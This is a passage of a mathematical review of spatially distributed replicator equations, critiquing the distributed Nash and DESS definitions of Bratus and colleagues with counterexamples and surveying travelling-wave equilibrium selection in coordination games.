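The last two games behave differently in space. In rock-scissors-paper with negative μ, each strategy earns μ/3 at equilibrium. Every wave decays in the linear equation, so the uniform state is stable at all diffusion rates. In the hypercycle, β is 1/3, and slow diffusion destabilises the uniform state. Adding the same positive constant to all payoffs raises β but leaves c·Ac unchanged, so the test for a DESS cannot detect instability caused by crowding.

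### Patterns in two games

Bratus' and colleagues simulated the running example with diffusion rates of 0.03 and 0.02. The population left the uniform state and settled into a stable patterned one. They found several such patterns, each reached from a different set of starting profiles.

They also argue that stationary states can have any number of oscillations if diffusion is slow enough. If a stationary pattern is placed next to its mirror image and the pair is compressed to the original length, the waves become half as wide and diffusion acts on them four times as strongly. The compressed pattern is therefore stationary when the diffusion rates are a quarter as large. Repeating this gives ever finer stationary patterns, though they are not necessarily stable.

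Their second computation used a cyclic game with four strategies:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| payoff to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| payoff to 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| payoff to 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| payoff to 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

At the equal mix, every strategy earns 2.3/4 = 0.575. This mix is an ESS, so it passes the test for a DESS. Strategies 1 and 3 diffuse at a rate of 0.03, and strategies 2 and 4 at 0.02. The rates sum to 0.1, which is above the threshold of 0.058, but the first mode still grows at a rate of about 0.33.

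The population settled into patterns in which strategies 1 and 3 had the same profile, as did strategies 2 and 4. The mean payoff over the region reached 1.54, almost 2.7 times its value in the uniform state. Bratus' and colleagues state more generally that, when a uniform state is a DESS, the mean payoff ends up at least as high as β.

The higher payoff comes from crowding. To see how, suppose all four strategies diffused at one rate d. The population could then keep the equal mix everywhere and vary only in density, with u(x) = s(x)ŵ, where s averages 1. A stationary state of this kind satisfies

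d s″ + s(βs − f) = 0.

Each strategy's total is still exactly a quarter, but individuals at x receive a payoff of βs(x). The mean payoff is β ∫ s² dx, which exceeds β unless s is 1 everywhere, because most individuals live where s is high. For d = 0.025, a single peak at one end of the interval gives a mean payoff of about β²/(9d) ≈ 1.47, close to the 1.54 in the simulation. The density at that end is nearly four times the average.

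Bratus and colleagues later simulated a network of six types of self-copying molecule under the same regulation. The population became uniform at diffusion rates of 0.4 and 0.5, and formed a pattern at rates ten times smaller. In both cases three types survived and three died out, as in the well-mixed system. Results of this kind led Novozhilov and colleagues to conjecture that the spatial equation behaves like the ordinary replicator equation if mean-value stability replaces the usual notion of stability.

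### Games between two populations

In some conflicts the players have different roles, such as male and female, and each plays only against members of the other population. Yakushkina (2016), in *A Distributed Replicator System Corresponding to a Bimatrix Game*, extended the distributed Nash equilibrium to this case. One population has payoff matrix A and the other B, and the total of each population is held constant separately. A pair of profiles ŵ^A and ŵ^B is a distributed Nash equilibrium if, for all profiles u and v in the respective integral simplexes,

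∫ u·Aŵ^B dx ≤ ∫ ŵ^A·Aŵ^B dx and ∫ v·Bŵ^A dx ≤ ∫ ŵ^B·Bŵ^A dx.

Neither population could then gain by choosing different strategies and places while the other stays as it is. For uniform profiles, the two conditions again reduce to the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Yakushkina also extends to this case the theorem that Lyapunov stable interior states are distributed Nash equilibria.

Another theorem states that if an interior equilibrium is Lyapunov stable without movement, it remains stable as a uniform state at all positive diffusion rates. The proof shows only that the growth rates in each spatial mode have a negative sum, which is necessary but not sufficient for stability.

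Yakushkina tested the model on the "battle of the sexes", a game about parental care in which males are either fickle or loyal and females either insist on a long courtship or don't. In well-mixed populations, the shares of each strategy circle the equilibrium forever. With all diffusion rates at 0.02, an uneven starting distribution gradually became uniform.

The second test was an asymmetric Hawk-Dove game between natives and invaders. Its interior equilibrium is a saddle, which attracts some nearby states and repels others. Uneven starting profiles again became uniform at a diffusion rate of 0.02, and Yakushkina attributes the stability of the resulting state to diffusion. But diffusion cannot fully stabilize the saddle, because a small uniform disturbance still grows.

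## Do the distributed definitions keep their game-theoretic meaning?

Unlike the ordinary definitions, the distributed ones let newcomers choose where to settle and let population density vary from place to place. These differences make several of the theorems false as stated, and the two-strategy game used as the running example is one of the counterexamples.

No correction to the paper by Bratus' and colleagues seems to exist. The journal's page for the paper carries no notice of one, and a database of mathematical publications lists four later works that cite it, none titled as a correction. In later papers, Novozhilov and colleagues restate the results unchanged, Bratus and colleagues write that similar results hold for a modified equation, and Yakushkina extends one proof to two populations by analogy. The counterexamples and calculations below use only the published definitions and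 equations, and they are not from these papers except where the text names one.

### Newcomers can gather where payoffs are highest

Let ŵ(x) be the residents' profile, and let M be the highest payoff that any strategy earns against them at any place. Newcomers who all use that strategy and settle close to that place earn almost M on average. The definition of a distributed Nash equilibrium covers such newcomers, because a narrow peak is a profile in the integral simplex. The residents must therefore average at least M. No resident can earn more than M, so every resident earns exactly M.

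A distributed Nash equilibrium thus requires equal payoffs for all strategies at all the places they occupy, as in an ideal free distribution. Few stationary states can meet this condition. Under global regulation, a stationary profile satisfies

d_i Δŵ_i + ŵ_i [(Aŵ)_i − f] = 0,

where f is the residents' mean payoff over the region. If every resident earns M, then f = M and the second term is zero everywhere. That leaves Δŵ_i = 0, and with a no-flux boundary only a constant profile satisfies this equation. A stationary distributed Nash equilibrium is therefore always uniform, and its mix is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to each population in Yakushkina's version.

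The stable patterns that Bratus' and colleagues found in the running example are not uniform, so they cannot be distributed Nash equilibria. They contradict the theorem that every stable stationary state with all strategies present everywhere is a distributed Nash equilibrium.

A simpler version of the example shows how far such a state can be from equilibrium. If both strategies diffuse at the rate 0.025, one stationary state has the mix (1/3, 2/3) everywhere and a narrow peak of density at one end of the interval. The mean payoff is about 1/(9 × 0.025) ≈ 4.4. At the top of the peak, the density is about 6.7 times the average and everyone earns about 6.7, so a newcomer who settled there would earn about one and a half times the mean payoff.

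The peak doesn't grow, even though payoffs there are high, because its inhabitants and their offspring keep moving to places where payoffs are low. In a well-mixed population, a strategy that earns more than the mean must gain in share, but in a region its growth also depends on where its users move.

### What the stability theorem establishes

The gap in the proof is in its first step, which assumes that if any newcomers out-earn the residents, some newcomers spread evenly over the region do too. But newcomers who gather in one place may out-earn the residents even if evenly spread newcomers do not. In the example with one peak, evenly spread newcomers average only 1, against the residents' 4.4.

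The rest of the proof therefore rules out only evenly spread rivals, and for the states in the theorem this doesn't even require stability. Divide the stationary equation by ŵ_i and integrate over the region:

∫ (Aŵ)_i dx = f − d_i ∫ |∇ŵ_i|²/ŵ_i² dx.

The left-hand side is the mean payoff of newcomers who use strategy i and spread evenly, and the right-hand side is at most f. Every stationary state in which every strategy is present everywhere passes this weaker test, whether or not it is stable.

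Stability does matter for absent strategies. The same is true in a well-mixed population, where every interior rest point is automatically a Nash equilibrium. If an absent strategy's users would earn more than f when spread evenly, the argument of Bratus' and colleagues correctly shows that they increase and that the state is unstable. But an absent strategy that fails this test may still invade. While its users are rare, their growth rate is the largest value, over all functions φ on the region, of

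[∫ ((Aŵ)_j − f) φ² dx − d_j ∫ |∇φ|² dx] / ∫ φ² dx.

A constant φ gives the average advantage of evenly spread newcomers, so their growth rate is at least this average. The growth rate is at most their greatest advantage at any single place. It is close to the average when newcomers move very fast and close to the maximum when they move very slowly.

This gives distributed Nash equilibrium a meaning in terms of movement. At such an equilibrium, rare newcomers cannot grow in number, however slowly they move. A patterned state lacks this protection even against a resident strategy. Suppose some newcomers have the same payoffs as users of strategy i but diffuse at a lower rate d′. Putting φ = ŵ_i into the formula and using the stationary equation shows that they grow at a rate of at least

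(d_i − d′) ∫ |∇ŵ_i|² dx / ∫ ŵ_i² dx.

In the example with one peak, newcomers who move half as fast as the residents grow at a rate of at least 0.44. So slower movers can invade a stable pattern even if it resists every small disturbance made up of its own strategies at their existing diffusion rates.

### Waves that change the density

Waves cause the problem with the DESS test. A wave with amplitudes c adds c·Ac to the population's payoff advantage over a group with the uniform profile ŵ, and the test restricts c·Ac only when the entries of c sum to zero. The proof assumes that the totals have changed by at least a fixed amount, which keeps the waves from mattering. But the definition also covers profiles whose totals have not changed, where only the wave terms remain. Making the waves smaller doesn't change the sign of those terms.

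A single wave can have any amplitudes c at all. A uniform interior state is therefore a DESS exactly when

c·Ac < 0 for every non-zero c,

whether or not the entries of c sum to zero.

The running example fails this condition. Adding h cos(πx) to the densities of both strategies makes c proportional to (1, 1). For c = (1, 1), c·Ac is 4, the sum of the four payoffs. The population's mean payoff rises to 1 + 2h², again because of crowding, while a group with the original uniform profile still averages 1.

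If a wave changes the density but leaves the mix at ŵ, then c is proportional to ŵ, and c·Ac is a positive multiple of the equilibrium payoff β = ŵ·Aŵ. A uniform state with a positive β therefore cannot be a DESS, which rules out the uniform states of the three-member hypercycle and the cyclic game with four strategies. The uniform state of rock-scissors-paper with a negative payoff μ for ties is a DESS, because c·Ac = μ|c|², which is negative for every nonzero c.

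The original test would be correct if every place had to hold the same number of individuals, as in the equal-rate model. The entries of each wave would then also sum to zero, so the ordinary ESS condition would apply to the waves. Newcomers could not gather in one place, and a distributed Nash equilibrium would require only an ordinary Nash equilibrium at every place.

Where the full condition does hold, it guarantees more than stability in mean value. The linear equation for a wave gives

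d/dt ½ Σ c_i²/ŵ_i = c·Ac − λ_k Σ d_i c_i²/ŵ_i,

and both terms on the right are negative. For a uniform change in the mix, the same equation holds without the last term. All small disturbances therefore die away, whatever the diffusion rates, and the profiles return to ŵ along with the totals.

The full condition also repairs the proof that the totals converge. In that proof, the function W increases but might stop short of its maximum. If c·Ac ≤ −γ²|c|² for every c, then W rises at a rate of at least γ² ∫ |u − ŵ|² dx. Because W is bounded, the population can't stay at least a fixed distance from ŵ forever.

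A uniform state can be stable without being a DESS. In the running example, diffusion flattens every wave once the rates exceed about 0.134 and 0.089, even though c·Ac is positive for c = (1, 1). The corrected condition is sufficient for stability at all diffusion rates but not necessary for stability at particular rates.

### The condition on the sum of the diffusion rates

The condition Σ d_i > β/λ_1, which Bratus' and colleagues present as necessary for a stable uniform state, is not in fact necessary. The following game is a counterexample:

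| | against 1 | against 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| payoff to 1 | −4 | 6 |
| payoff to 2 | −1 | 3 |

The ESS is (1/2, 1/2), where both strategies earn β = 1. Choose diffusion rates with λ_1 d_1 = 0.05 and λ_1 d_2 = 0.9. These add up to 0.95, so the sum of the rates is below β/λ_1. The effects in the first mode, including movement, are:

| | surplus of 1 | surplus of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| growth of 1 | −2.05 | +3 |
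| growth of 2 | −0.5 | +0.6 |

The diagonal entries sum to −1.45 and the determinant is 0.27, so both growth rates are negative, about −0.22 and −1.23. On an interval, all finer modes also decay. Uniform deviations from the ESS shrink at rate 1.5. The uniform state is therefore stable even though it violates the supposedly necessary condition.

The condition fails here because strategy 1 does so badly against itself. Without movement, the effects of the two strategies on their own growth are −2 and +1.5, which already sum to −0.5, so diffusion only has to keep the determinant positive.

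For two-strategy games, Bratus' and colleagues give a more exact version of the condition:

Σ d_i > (1/λ_1) [β − c_1c_2/(c_1 + c_2)], with c_1 = a_11 − a_21 and c_2 = a_22 − a_12.

The minus sign inside the bracket should be a plus. With a plus, the inequality holds exactly when the first mode's growth rates have a negative sum. In the game above, the bracket is −0.5, so all diffusion rates satisfy the inequality. The paper's claim that the condition always holds for a hypercycle with two members supports this correction, because the claim is true only with the plus sign.

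If all strategies diffuse at the same rate d, stability requires d to be at least β/λ_1, because density waves would otherwise grow. The published condition is necessary in this case but much too weak. With four strategies, for example, it allows d to be a quarter of the rate that stability requires.

### Adding a constant to every payoff

In a well-mixed population, adding the same constant b to every payoff has no effect on the mix of strategies. Under global regulation, it changes the growth rate of every strategy at place x by

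b [S(x) − ∫ S² dx],

where S is the local density relative to the regional average. A positive constant favours growth in crowded places and a negative one favours growth in sparse places.

Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the running example gives −1.2, −0.9, −0.8 and −1.1. With diffusion rates of 0.03 and 0.02, the subtraction changes the first mode's growth rates from about 0.77 and −0.40 to about −0.40 and −1.23. The uniform state is now stable at these diffusion rates and, because it now meets the full DESS condition, at all others.

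One rate has stayed at about −0.40, while the other has fallen from 0.77 by almost exactly 2. The wave whose rate fell contains 2.18 extra users of strategy 2 for every extra user of strategy 1, close to the ratio of 2 to 1 at the ESS. It therefore changes almost only the density, and the constant acts on density. The other wave mostly changes the mix of strategies, so the constant barely affects it.

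Clusters can form even when there is only one strategy. If its users earn a positive payoff a from each other, a first-mode wave in their density grows at the rate a − λ_1 d, so the uniform state is unstable when d is below a/λ_1. Bratus and colleagues found this threshold for a single surviving type of molecule that promotes its own replication, and proved that patterned stationary states exist below it on the unit interval. Strategic conflict cannot cause these clusters, because the population has only one strategy.

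The models of regulation can now be compared on one game. Consider a small wave whose deviation in the mix is q and whose relative surplus of individuals is s. Under each kind of regulation, the growth rate of strategy i changes by (Aq)_i plus a term common to all strategies:

- −p̂·Aq under local regulation
- −γs under density-dependent regulation
- +βs under global regulation

Global regulation therefore affects small waves in the same way as density-dependent regulation with a crowding effect of −β. In the running example with F(N) = −κN, the crowding effect γ is 1. Subtracting 2 from the payoffs under global regulation changes β from 1 to −1, which gives the same linear equation as in that example.

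The next table shows the larger of the two growth rates in the first mode, with diffusion rates of 0.03 and 0.02 on the unit interval. All three versions of the game have the same replicator equation. The third version is the textbook Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 0.4 and an injury cost of 1.2.

| Payoffs | Local regulation | Density-dependent regulation, F(N) = −κN | Global regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
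| 0.8, 1.1; 1.2, 0.9 | −0.22 | −0.40 | +0.77 |
| the same payoffs minus 2 | −0.22 | population dies out | −0.40 |
| Hawk-Dove: −0.4, 0.4; 0, 0.2 | −0.22 | −0.27 | −0.06 |

Under local regulation, the constants cancel and the ESS is stable, as Vickers's theorem guarantees. The uniform state is unstable only in the case that Bratus' and colleagues simulated. If they had used the textbook payoffs with the same diffusion rates, small disturbances would have died away.

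The dependence on constants is less of a problem for the molecules that inspired global regulation. For them, a_ij measures how strongly molecule j speeds up the copying of molecule i, and zero means no effect, so adding a constant would describe different chemistry. But in a game, only differences between strategies' payoffs should matter, so this dependence means that distributed stability is not a property of the game alone.

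### Totals over the region

The distributed definitions are best read as conditions on regional totals. For a uniform state, they amount to the ordinary Nash and ESS conditions on those totals. For a DESS, this holds only when the waves are small compared with the change in the totals.

There is also evidence that totals determine which strategies survive. In *Предельное поведение пространственно распределенных репликаторных систем*, Братусь, Новожилов and Посвянский (2014) conclude that adding space under global regulation doesn't help more types persist. They write that, for a given payoff matrix, whether all types persist depends on the same properties as in a well-mixed population.

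The totals themselves can differ, however. In a patterned state where all strategies diffuse at the same rate and the mix is ŵ everywhere, they match the ordinary equilibrium exactly. With unequal rates, they generally don't. For any stationary state of the running example with both strategies present everywhere, the stationary equations give

w̄_1 = 1/3 + (d_1 I_1 − d_2 I_2)/0.6, where I_i = ∫ |∇w_i|²/w_i² dx.

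Small patterned states exist at diffusion rates close to 0.134 and 0.089, where the uniform state loses stability. If the density of strategy 1 varies by 20% on either side of its average, the density of strategy 2 varies by about 29%. Strategy 1's total is then about 0.317 instead of 0.333. Stability in mean value requires the population's totals to converge to those of the ESS. If a population settled into this pattern, its totals would be close to those of the ESS but would not converge to them.

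In the modified equation of Bratus and colleagues, which they call global regulation of the second kind, the totals do match exactly:

∂u_i/∂t = u_i [(Au)_i − f(t) + d_i Δu_i].

In a stationary state with every strategy present everywhere, the bracket must be zero. Integrating it removes the diffusion term and leaves (Aū)_i = f for every strategy, which is the ordinary equilibrium condition for the totals. For example, suppose two strategies each earn 1 against themselves and 0 against the other, and d_1 = 1/π². One family of stationary states is

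u_1 = 1/2 + h cos(πx), u_2 = 1/2,

for any h between 0 and 1/2. Each strategy's total is 1/2, as at the interior equilibrium of the well-mixed game.

This exact match depends on an unusual model of movement. Integrating u_i d_i Δu_i over the region gives −d_i ∫ |∇u_i|² dx, so movement alone reduces the total population whenever its density is uneven, and f(t) must make up the loss. Bratus and colleagues suggest interpreting the equation as diffusion through a porous medium whose porosity falls as the density rises. Uneven densities also require special diffusion rates. In the example, u_1 can vary across the region only if d_1 is 1/π² divided by a perfect square.

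Bratus and colleagues state a version of the Nash condition for this model too, which requires that no newcomers earn more than f on average in a stable state. The patterns in the example violate this condition. Newcomers who use strategy 1 and spread evenly over the interval earn f = 1/2, but those who gather at the left end earn almost 1/2 + h.

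## Which of two stable strategies takes over?

In a coordination game with two strategies, each strategy does best against itself, so a population in which everyone uses the same strategy is an ESS, whichever strategy it is. In a well-mixed population, the starting shares determine which strategy takes over. In a spatially distributed population, each strategy can occupy its own territory, with a border between them. In *Equilibrium selection via travelling waves*, Hofbauer (1998) imagines that an iron curtain has allowed two parts of the world to settle on different equilibria, and asks which one survives when the curtain falls.

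Adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix has no effect in the equal-rate model or under local regulation, so two positive numbers are enough to describe any such game:

| | against 1 | against 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| payoff to 1 | α | 0 |
| payoff to 2 | 0 | β |

Here α = a_11 − a_21 is what an individual loses by using strategy 2 against strategy 1, and β = a_22 − a_12 is what it loses by the opposite mistake. If p is the share of strategy 1, the replicator equation is

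dp/dt = g(p), with g(p) = p(1 − p)[αp − β(1 − p)].

Strategy 1 spreads if its share exceeds p* = β/(α + β) and declines if its share is smaller. With α = 3 and β = 2, the threshold is 40%.

### The speed of the front

Suppose that both strategies diffuse at the rate d and that density is even. Strategy 1 occupies the left of a long line and strategy 2 the right. A travelling wave is a front that keeps its shape P while moving at a constant speed c, so p(x, t) = P(x − ct). Substituting this into the equal-rate equation gives

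d P″ + c P′ + g(P) = 0.

Try a profile with the slope P′ = −kP(1 − P), which falls smoothly from 1 to 0. Its second derivative is k²P(1 − P)(1 − 2P), so every term contains the factor P(1 − P). Dividing by it leaves

dk²(1 − 2P) − ck + (α + β)P − β = 0.

This has to hold for every value of P. The terms with P require k² = (α + β)/(2d), and the remaining terms then give

c = (α − β) √(d/(2(α + β))).

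With α = 3, β = 2 and d = 1, the front moves to the right at a speed of about 0.32, and strategy 1 replaces strategy 2. Strategy 1's share falls from 90% to 10% over a distance of about 2.8 units.

The direction of the front doesn't depend on the exact profile. Multiplying the wave equation by P′ and integrating over the line gives

c ∫ (P′)² dx = ∫ g(p) dp = (α − β)/12,

where p runs from 0 to 1 in the second integral. Every mix from all strategy 2 to all strategy 1 occurs somewhere in the front, and the front moves in favour of the strategy that selection favours on balance over all these mixes.

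The strategy that takes over is the risk-dominant one, which earns more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to use either strategy. Against such an opponent, strategy 1 earns α/2 on average and strategy 2 earns β/2. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced risk dominance as a way to choose between the equilibria of a game played by rational players. Here diffusion leads to the same equilibrium even though the individuals do not reason about the game.

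The strategy that takes over need not be the one that is better for everyone. In a stag hunt, for example, two stag hunters earn 4 each, a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter earns 0, and a hare hunter always earns 3, so α = 1 for stag hunting and β = 3 for hare hunting. Hare hunting spreads at a speed of about 0.71√d, and each individual's payoff falls from 4 to 3 where it takes over.

### How large a cluster has to be

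The calculation so far gives strategy 1 half of the line to start with. Now suppose that everyone uses strategy 2 except in one cluster. Diffusion wears the cluster away at its edges, while selection builds up its centre wherever strategy 1 is above the threshold. The two effects cancel in a standing pulse, a stationary profile with a single hump. For α = 3, β = 2 and d = 1, the pulse is

P(x) = 6/(7 + 2 cosh(√2 x)).

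In the pulse, strategy 1's share peaks at 2/3, and the pulse is about 3.4 units wide at half that height. The pulse is unstable. A cluster of strategy 1 dies out if the strategy's share is smaller than in the pulse at every point, and spreads along the whole line if the share is larger at every point.

Strategy 1 can therefore win from a tiny share of the total population. On a line 1,000 units long, the pulse contains about 0.24% of all individuals, whereas strategy 1 would need more than 40% in a well-mixed population. An ESS resists newcomers who are rare everywhere, and the comparison principle guarantees that strategy 1 dies out if its share is below 40% at every place. But newcomers who are rare overall may be common in one place, and the ESS inequality doesn't rule out their spread there because it covers only mixes close to the ESS.

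The risk-dominant strategy has the stronger kind of stability. No cluster of strategy 2 can take over a line occupied by strategy 1, because the fronts at the cluster's two ends move towards each other. A cluster 20 units long disappears after roughly 32 units of time. Following Paul Fife's work, Hofbauer lists several equivalent conditions for equations of this type in *Equilibrium Selection*: the front moves in a strategy's favour, the integral of g favours it, a standing pulse of it exists, and it takes over from any sufficiently long stretch in which nearly everyone uses it.

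Clusters matter in the same way in genetics. A favourable gene of the kind Fisher studied tends to spread wherever it appears, but some variants, such as chromosome translocations, increase only when they are already common. In *Spatial waves of advance with bistable dynamics*, Barton and Turelli (2011) use a cubic curve like g to derive conditions sufficient to start or stop the spread of such variants.

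In two dimensions, the curvature of a cluster's border also works against its growth. For a round cluster of radius R, the Laplace operator contains an extra term that pushes the front inwards at speed d/R, so the cluster grows only if R exceeds roughly d/c, which is about 3.2 units in the example. This estimate is rough because the front is almost as wide as this radius.

### When one strategy moves faster

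Hutson and Vickers asked what happens when the strategies diffuse at different rates under local regulation. With n_1 and n_2 for the numbers of individuals, their equations are

∂n_1/∂t = n_1n_2(αn_1 − βn_2)/(n_1 + n_2)² + d_1 ∂²n_1/∂x²,

∂n_2/∂t = −n_1n_2(αn_1 − βn_2)/(n_1 + n_2)² + d_2 ∂²n_2/∂x².

Strategy 2 now starts on the left and strategy 1 on the right, so a positive speed c means strategy 2 wins. Hutson and Vickers call the winner the dominant ESS.

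Selection moves individuals from one strategy to the other without changing their total. Adding the two wave equations therefore removes selection, and integrating the sum gives

d_1n_1′ + d_2n_2′ + c(n_1 + n_2 − 1) = 0,

if the density far to the left is 1. At both ends of the line the slopes are zero, so a front can move at a constant speed only if the density is the same on both sides. A front that stands still has c = 0 and must instead keep d_1n_1 + d_2n_2 constant, which allows different densities. Standing fronts are therefore not simply the slowest moving ones, and this complicates the proofs.

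The standing front nevertheless gives the criterion for who wins. Let ρ = d_1/d_2. Where strategy 1 has a share p in a standing front, the density is proportional to 1/(1 + (ρ − 1)p). Multiplying the stationary equation for n_1 by its slope and integrating, as in the case of equal rates, gives

∫ p(1 − p)[αp − β(1 − p)]/(1 + (ρ − 1)p)³ dp = 0,

with p again running from 0 to 1. If strategy 1 diffuses faster, ρ is greater than 1, and the denominator reduces the weight of the mixes in which strategy 1 is common. Those are the mixes in which it does well. Solving for β/α gives a function of ρ alone, which is unrelated to the crowding function F(N):

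F(ρ) = [2ρ(ρ + 2) ln ρ − (ρ − 1)(5ρ + 1)] / [ρ(ρ − 1)(ρ + 5) − 2ρ(2ρ + 1) ln ρ].

Strategy 2 can displace strategy 1 if β/α > F(ρ). When the rates are equal (ρ = 1), F(ρ) = 1, so the criterion is again risk dominance. Hutson and Vickers found that F(ρ) is close to ρ^(−0.61) for ρ between 0.05 and 20.

| Diffusion rate of strategy 1 relative to strategy 2 | Strategy 2 wins if β/α exceeds |
| --- | --- |
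| 1/3 | 1.94 |
| 1/2 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.24 |

Slow movement therefore helps a strategy. With α = 3 and β = 2, strategy 1 wins when both strategies diffuse at the same rate, but loses if it diffuses more than about 1.96 times as fast as strategy 2.

Two existence theorems support the criterion. If β/α > F(ρ), there are waves in which strategy 2 invades a population at the unstable mix p*, at every speed above a certain bound. The more important theorem concerns fronts between the two ESSs. It states that such a front exists for some positive speed, provided also that

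α/β + 2d_1/d_2 > 1.

The extra condition holds automatically unless the winner diffuses more than twice as fast as the loser. Hutson and Vickers regard it as a limitation of the proof, because their simulations produced stable waves even when the condition failed.

The proof varies the speed c and follows the solution that leaves the all-strategy-2 state. If c is small, strategy 2 runs out before the population reaches its proper density. If c is large, the solution ends at the unstable mix. At some speed in between, it must reach the state in which everyone uses strategy 1.

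In Hutson and Vickers's numerical example, α = 1, β = 2, d_1 = 1 and d_2 = 3. Strategy 2 wins narrowly, because the ratio is 2 and the threshold is 1.94. As the front approaches a place, the number of individuals using strategy 1 there rises at first and then falls sharply. The rise occurs because fast-moving users of strategy 2 arrive ahead of the front, where they are rare and do badly, and selection replaces them with users of strategy 1. Hutson and Vickers warn that short-term observations may not reveal the eventual winner.

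They also found strong numerical evidence that the direction of the front predicts whether a cluster of newcomers can grow, but thought this would probably be very difficult to prove when the rates are unequal.

### When fast movers win

These results are for a full habitat. In unoccupied territory, Hutson and Vickers note, mobility is clearly an advantage, at least to begin with.

A front can itself create partly empty territory. Kenne (2026), in *Complete characterization of the sign of the wave speed in the symmetric*, studied two competing species with the growth rates

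1 − n_1 − kn_2 and 1 − n_2 − kn_1, with k > 1.

In the model Kenne studied, each type suffers more from the other type than from its own, as in a coordination game with α = β, but crowding limits growth and contests matter more where density is high. Kenne proved that the faster-diffusing type advances for every k above 1 and every pair of unequal diffusion rates. In Hutson and Vickers's model, by contrast, the slower-diffusing type always advances when α = β.

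Earlier proofs covered only parts of the range, such as very strong competition or very unequal diffusion rates. Kenne's proof shows, without estimating the speed, that it varies smoothly with k and with the ratio of the diffusion rates, and that a front can stand still only if the rates are equal. The speed therefore cannot change sign while the same species diffuses faster, so a known exact solution for one choice of these parameters determines the sign everywhere.

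The opposite results are likely due to a difference in population density at the border. In Kenne's model, a place with equal numbers of both species can support a density of only 2/(k + 1), compared with 1 in either species' own territory. With k = 2, this is a third less, which leaves vacant space that faster movers reach first. Under local regulation there is no vacant space, and fast movers only lower their own numbers near the border. Whether mobility helps therefore depends on whether contests reduce the number of individuals at a place or only change which strategy they use.

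### Does the rule of adaptation matter?

Risk dominance depends only on payoffs, but the speed of a front also depends on how quickly strategies change in response to payoffs. In a symmetric game with equal diffusion rates, the rate of this response doesn't affect which strategy takes over. It can affect the outcome when the two players belong to different populations, A and B.

Suppose that members of A and B earn a_1 and b_1 when both use strategy 1, a_2 and b_2 when both use strategy 2, and nothing otherwise. Strategy 1 is better for members of A if its share in B exceeds θ_A = a_2/(a_1 + a_2), and better for members of B if its share in A exceeds θ_B = b_2/(b_1 + b_2). Strategy 1 is risk-dominant if a_1b_1 > a_2b_2, or equivalently if θ_A + θ_B < 1.

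Let u and v be the shares of strategy 1 in A and B. In suitable units of time, the replicator equations with diffusion are

∂u/∂t = u(1 − u)(v − θ_A) + d ∂²u/∂x²,

∂v/∂t = r v(1 − v)(u − θ_B) + d ∂²v/∂x²,

where r = (b_1 + b_2)/(a_1 + a_2) compares the size of the payoffs in the two populations. Multiplying all of B's payoffs by 10 leaves the thresholds, the Nash equilibria and risk dominance unchanged, but it makes B evolve ten times as fast relative to A.

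According to Hofbauer, the risk-dominant strategy wins if r = 1, and strategy 1 wins for every r if both thresholds are below 1/2. For some other pairs of thresholds, which form a petal-shaped region when plotted, the winner depends on r. When r is very small, strategy 1 wins if

θ_B < 1 − 3θ_A² + 2θ_A³.

For example, let a_1 = 7 and a_2 = 3, and let b_1 and b_2 be in the ratio 1 to 3. The thresholds are 0.3 and 0.75, so strategy 2 is risk-dominant and wins if r = 1. But the right-hand side of the last inequality is 0.784, so strategy 1 wins if B evolves slowly enough. In that case B's front is broad, and members of A quickly adopt strategy 1 wherever its share in B exceeds 30%. Members of B then meet strategy 1 across most of the front, including places where most of B still uses strategy 2.

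With more than two strategies, this dependence can make dominance non-transitive. *Travelling waves for games in economics and biology* (Hofbauer, Hutson and Vickers, 1997) constructs two-population coordination games in which one equilibrium drives out a second and the second drives out a third, but the first does not drive out the third. Risk dominance is transitive in these games because it ranks equilibria by the product a_ib_i, but the direction of a wave also depends on r, which differs from one pair of strategies to another.

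The discrepancy disappears if individuals follow the best-response rule, under which some of them at any moment switch to the strategy that is currently better at their location. The selection term for u is then 1 − u where v exceeds θ_A and −u elsewhere. This term does not depend on the size of the payoff difference, so r does not appear in it. Hofbauer and colleagues report that wave dominance coincides with risk dominance under this rule.

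A standing front shows why. Members of A change their preferred strategy where v = θ_A, and members of B where u = θ_B. The shares u and v follow the same S-shaped curve, with u centred on A's switching place and v on B's. This curve is symmetric, so its values at equal distances on either side of the centre sum to 1. θ_A and θ_B are two such values, because A's switching place is as far to one side of v's centre as B's is to the other side of u's centre. A front can therefore stand still only if θ_A + θ_B = 1, which means that neither strategy is risk-dominant.

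Hofbauer (1999), in *The spatially dominant equilibrium of a game*, calls an equilibrium spatially dominant if it takes over the whole space whenever it initially prevails in a large enough finite part. Deguchi (2017), in *A reaction-diffusion system arising in game theory*, proved a selection result for symmetric games with any finite number of strategies, if one of them is 1/2-dominant. A 1/2-dominant strategy is the best reply whenever at least half of the opponents use it, whatever the others do. In games with two strategies, 1/2-dominance is the same as risk dominance. The result does not cover all games with three or more strategies, because some have no 1/2-dominant strategy.

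### Fronts in an uneven population

A density gradient shifts the profile of shares towards the sparser side, so it can slow a front, stop it or push it back. In the example with α = 3, β = 2 and d = 1, strategy 1 stops advancing if the density ahead of it doubles every 4.4 units of distance.

An abrupt rise can be surprisingly small and still stop the front. Suppose that the habitat maintains a density N_L behind some point and a higher density N_R beyond it. The movement terms in the equation for p combine into (d/N²) ∂(N² ∂p/∂x)/∂x, so N² ∂p/∂x must have the same value on both sides of the point. A stationary front exists if

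(N_R/N_L)⁴ ≥ 1 + ∫₀¹ g dp / |∫₀^p* g dp|.

In the example, the right-hand side is about 2.95, so a 31% rise in density is enough. Nadin, Strugarek and Vauchelet (2017) prove that a sufficiently strong population gradient can stop fronts of this type, and they characterise the critical jump. They study *Wolbachia*, bacteria that biologists release in mosquitoes and that may spread only when already common.

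A density gradient can even reverse the advance of a strategy that always earns more. *On a Finite Population Variation of the Fisher-KPP Equation* (Griffin, 2023) gives an exact solution of a prisoner's dilemma in which a dense population of cooperators overwhelms the defectors. The density in this solution increases without limit, about 7.7-fold per unit of distance, so the cooperators have an endless supply of migrants. In Griffin's simulations of a closed interval, the defectors eventually took over.

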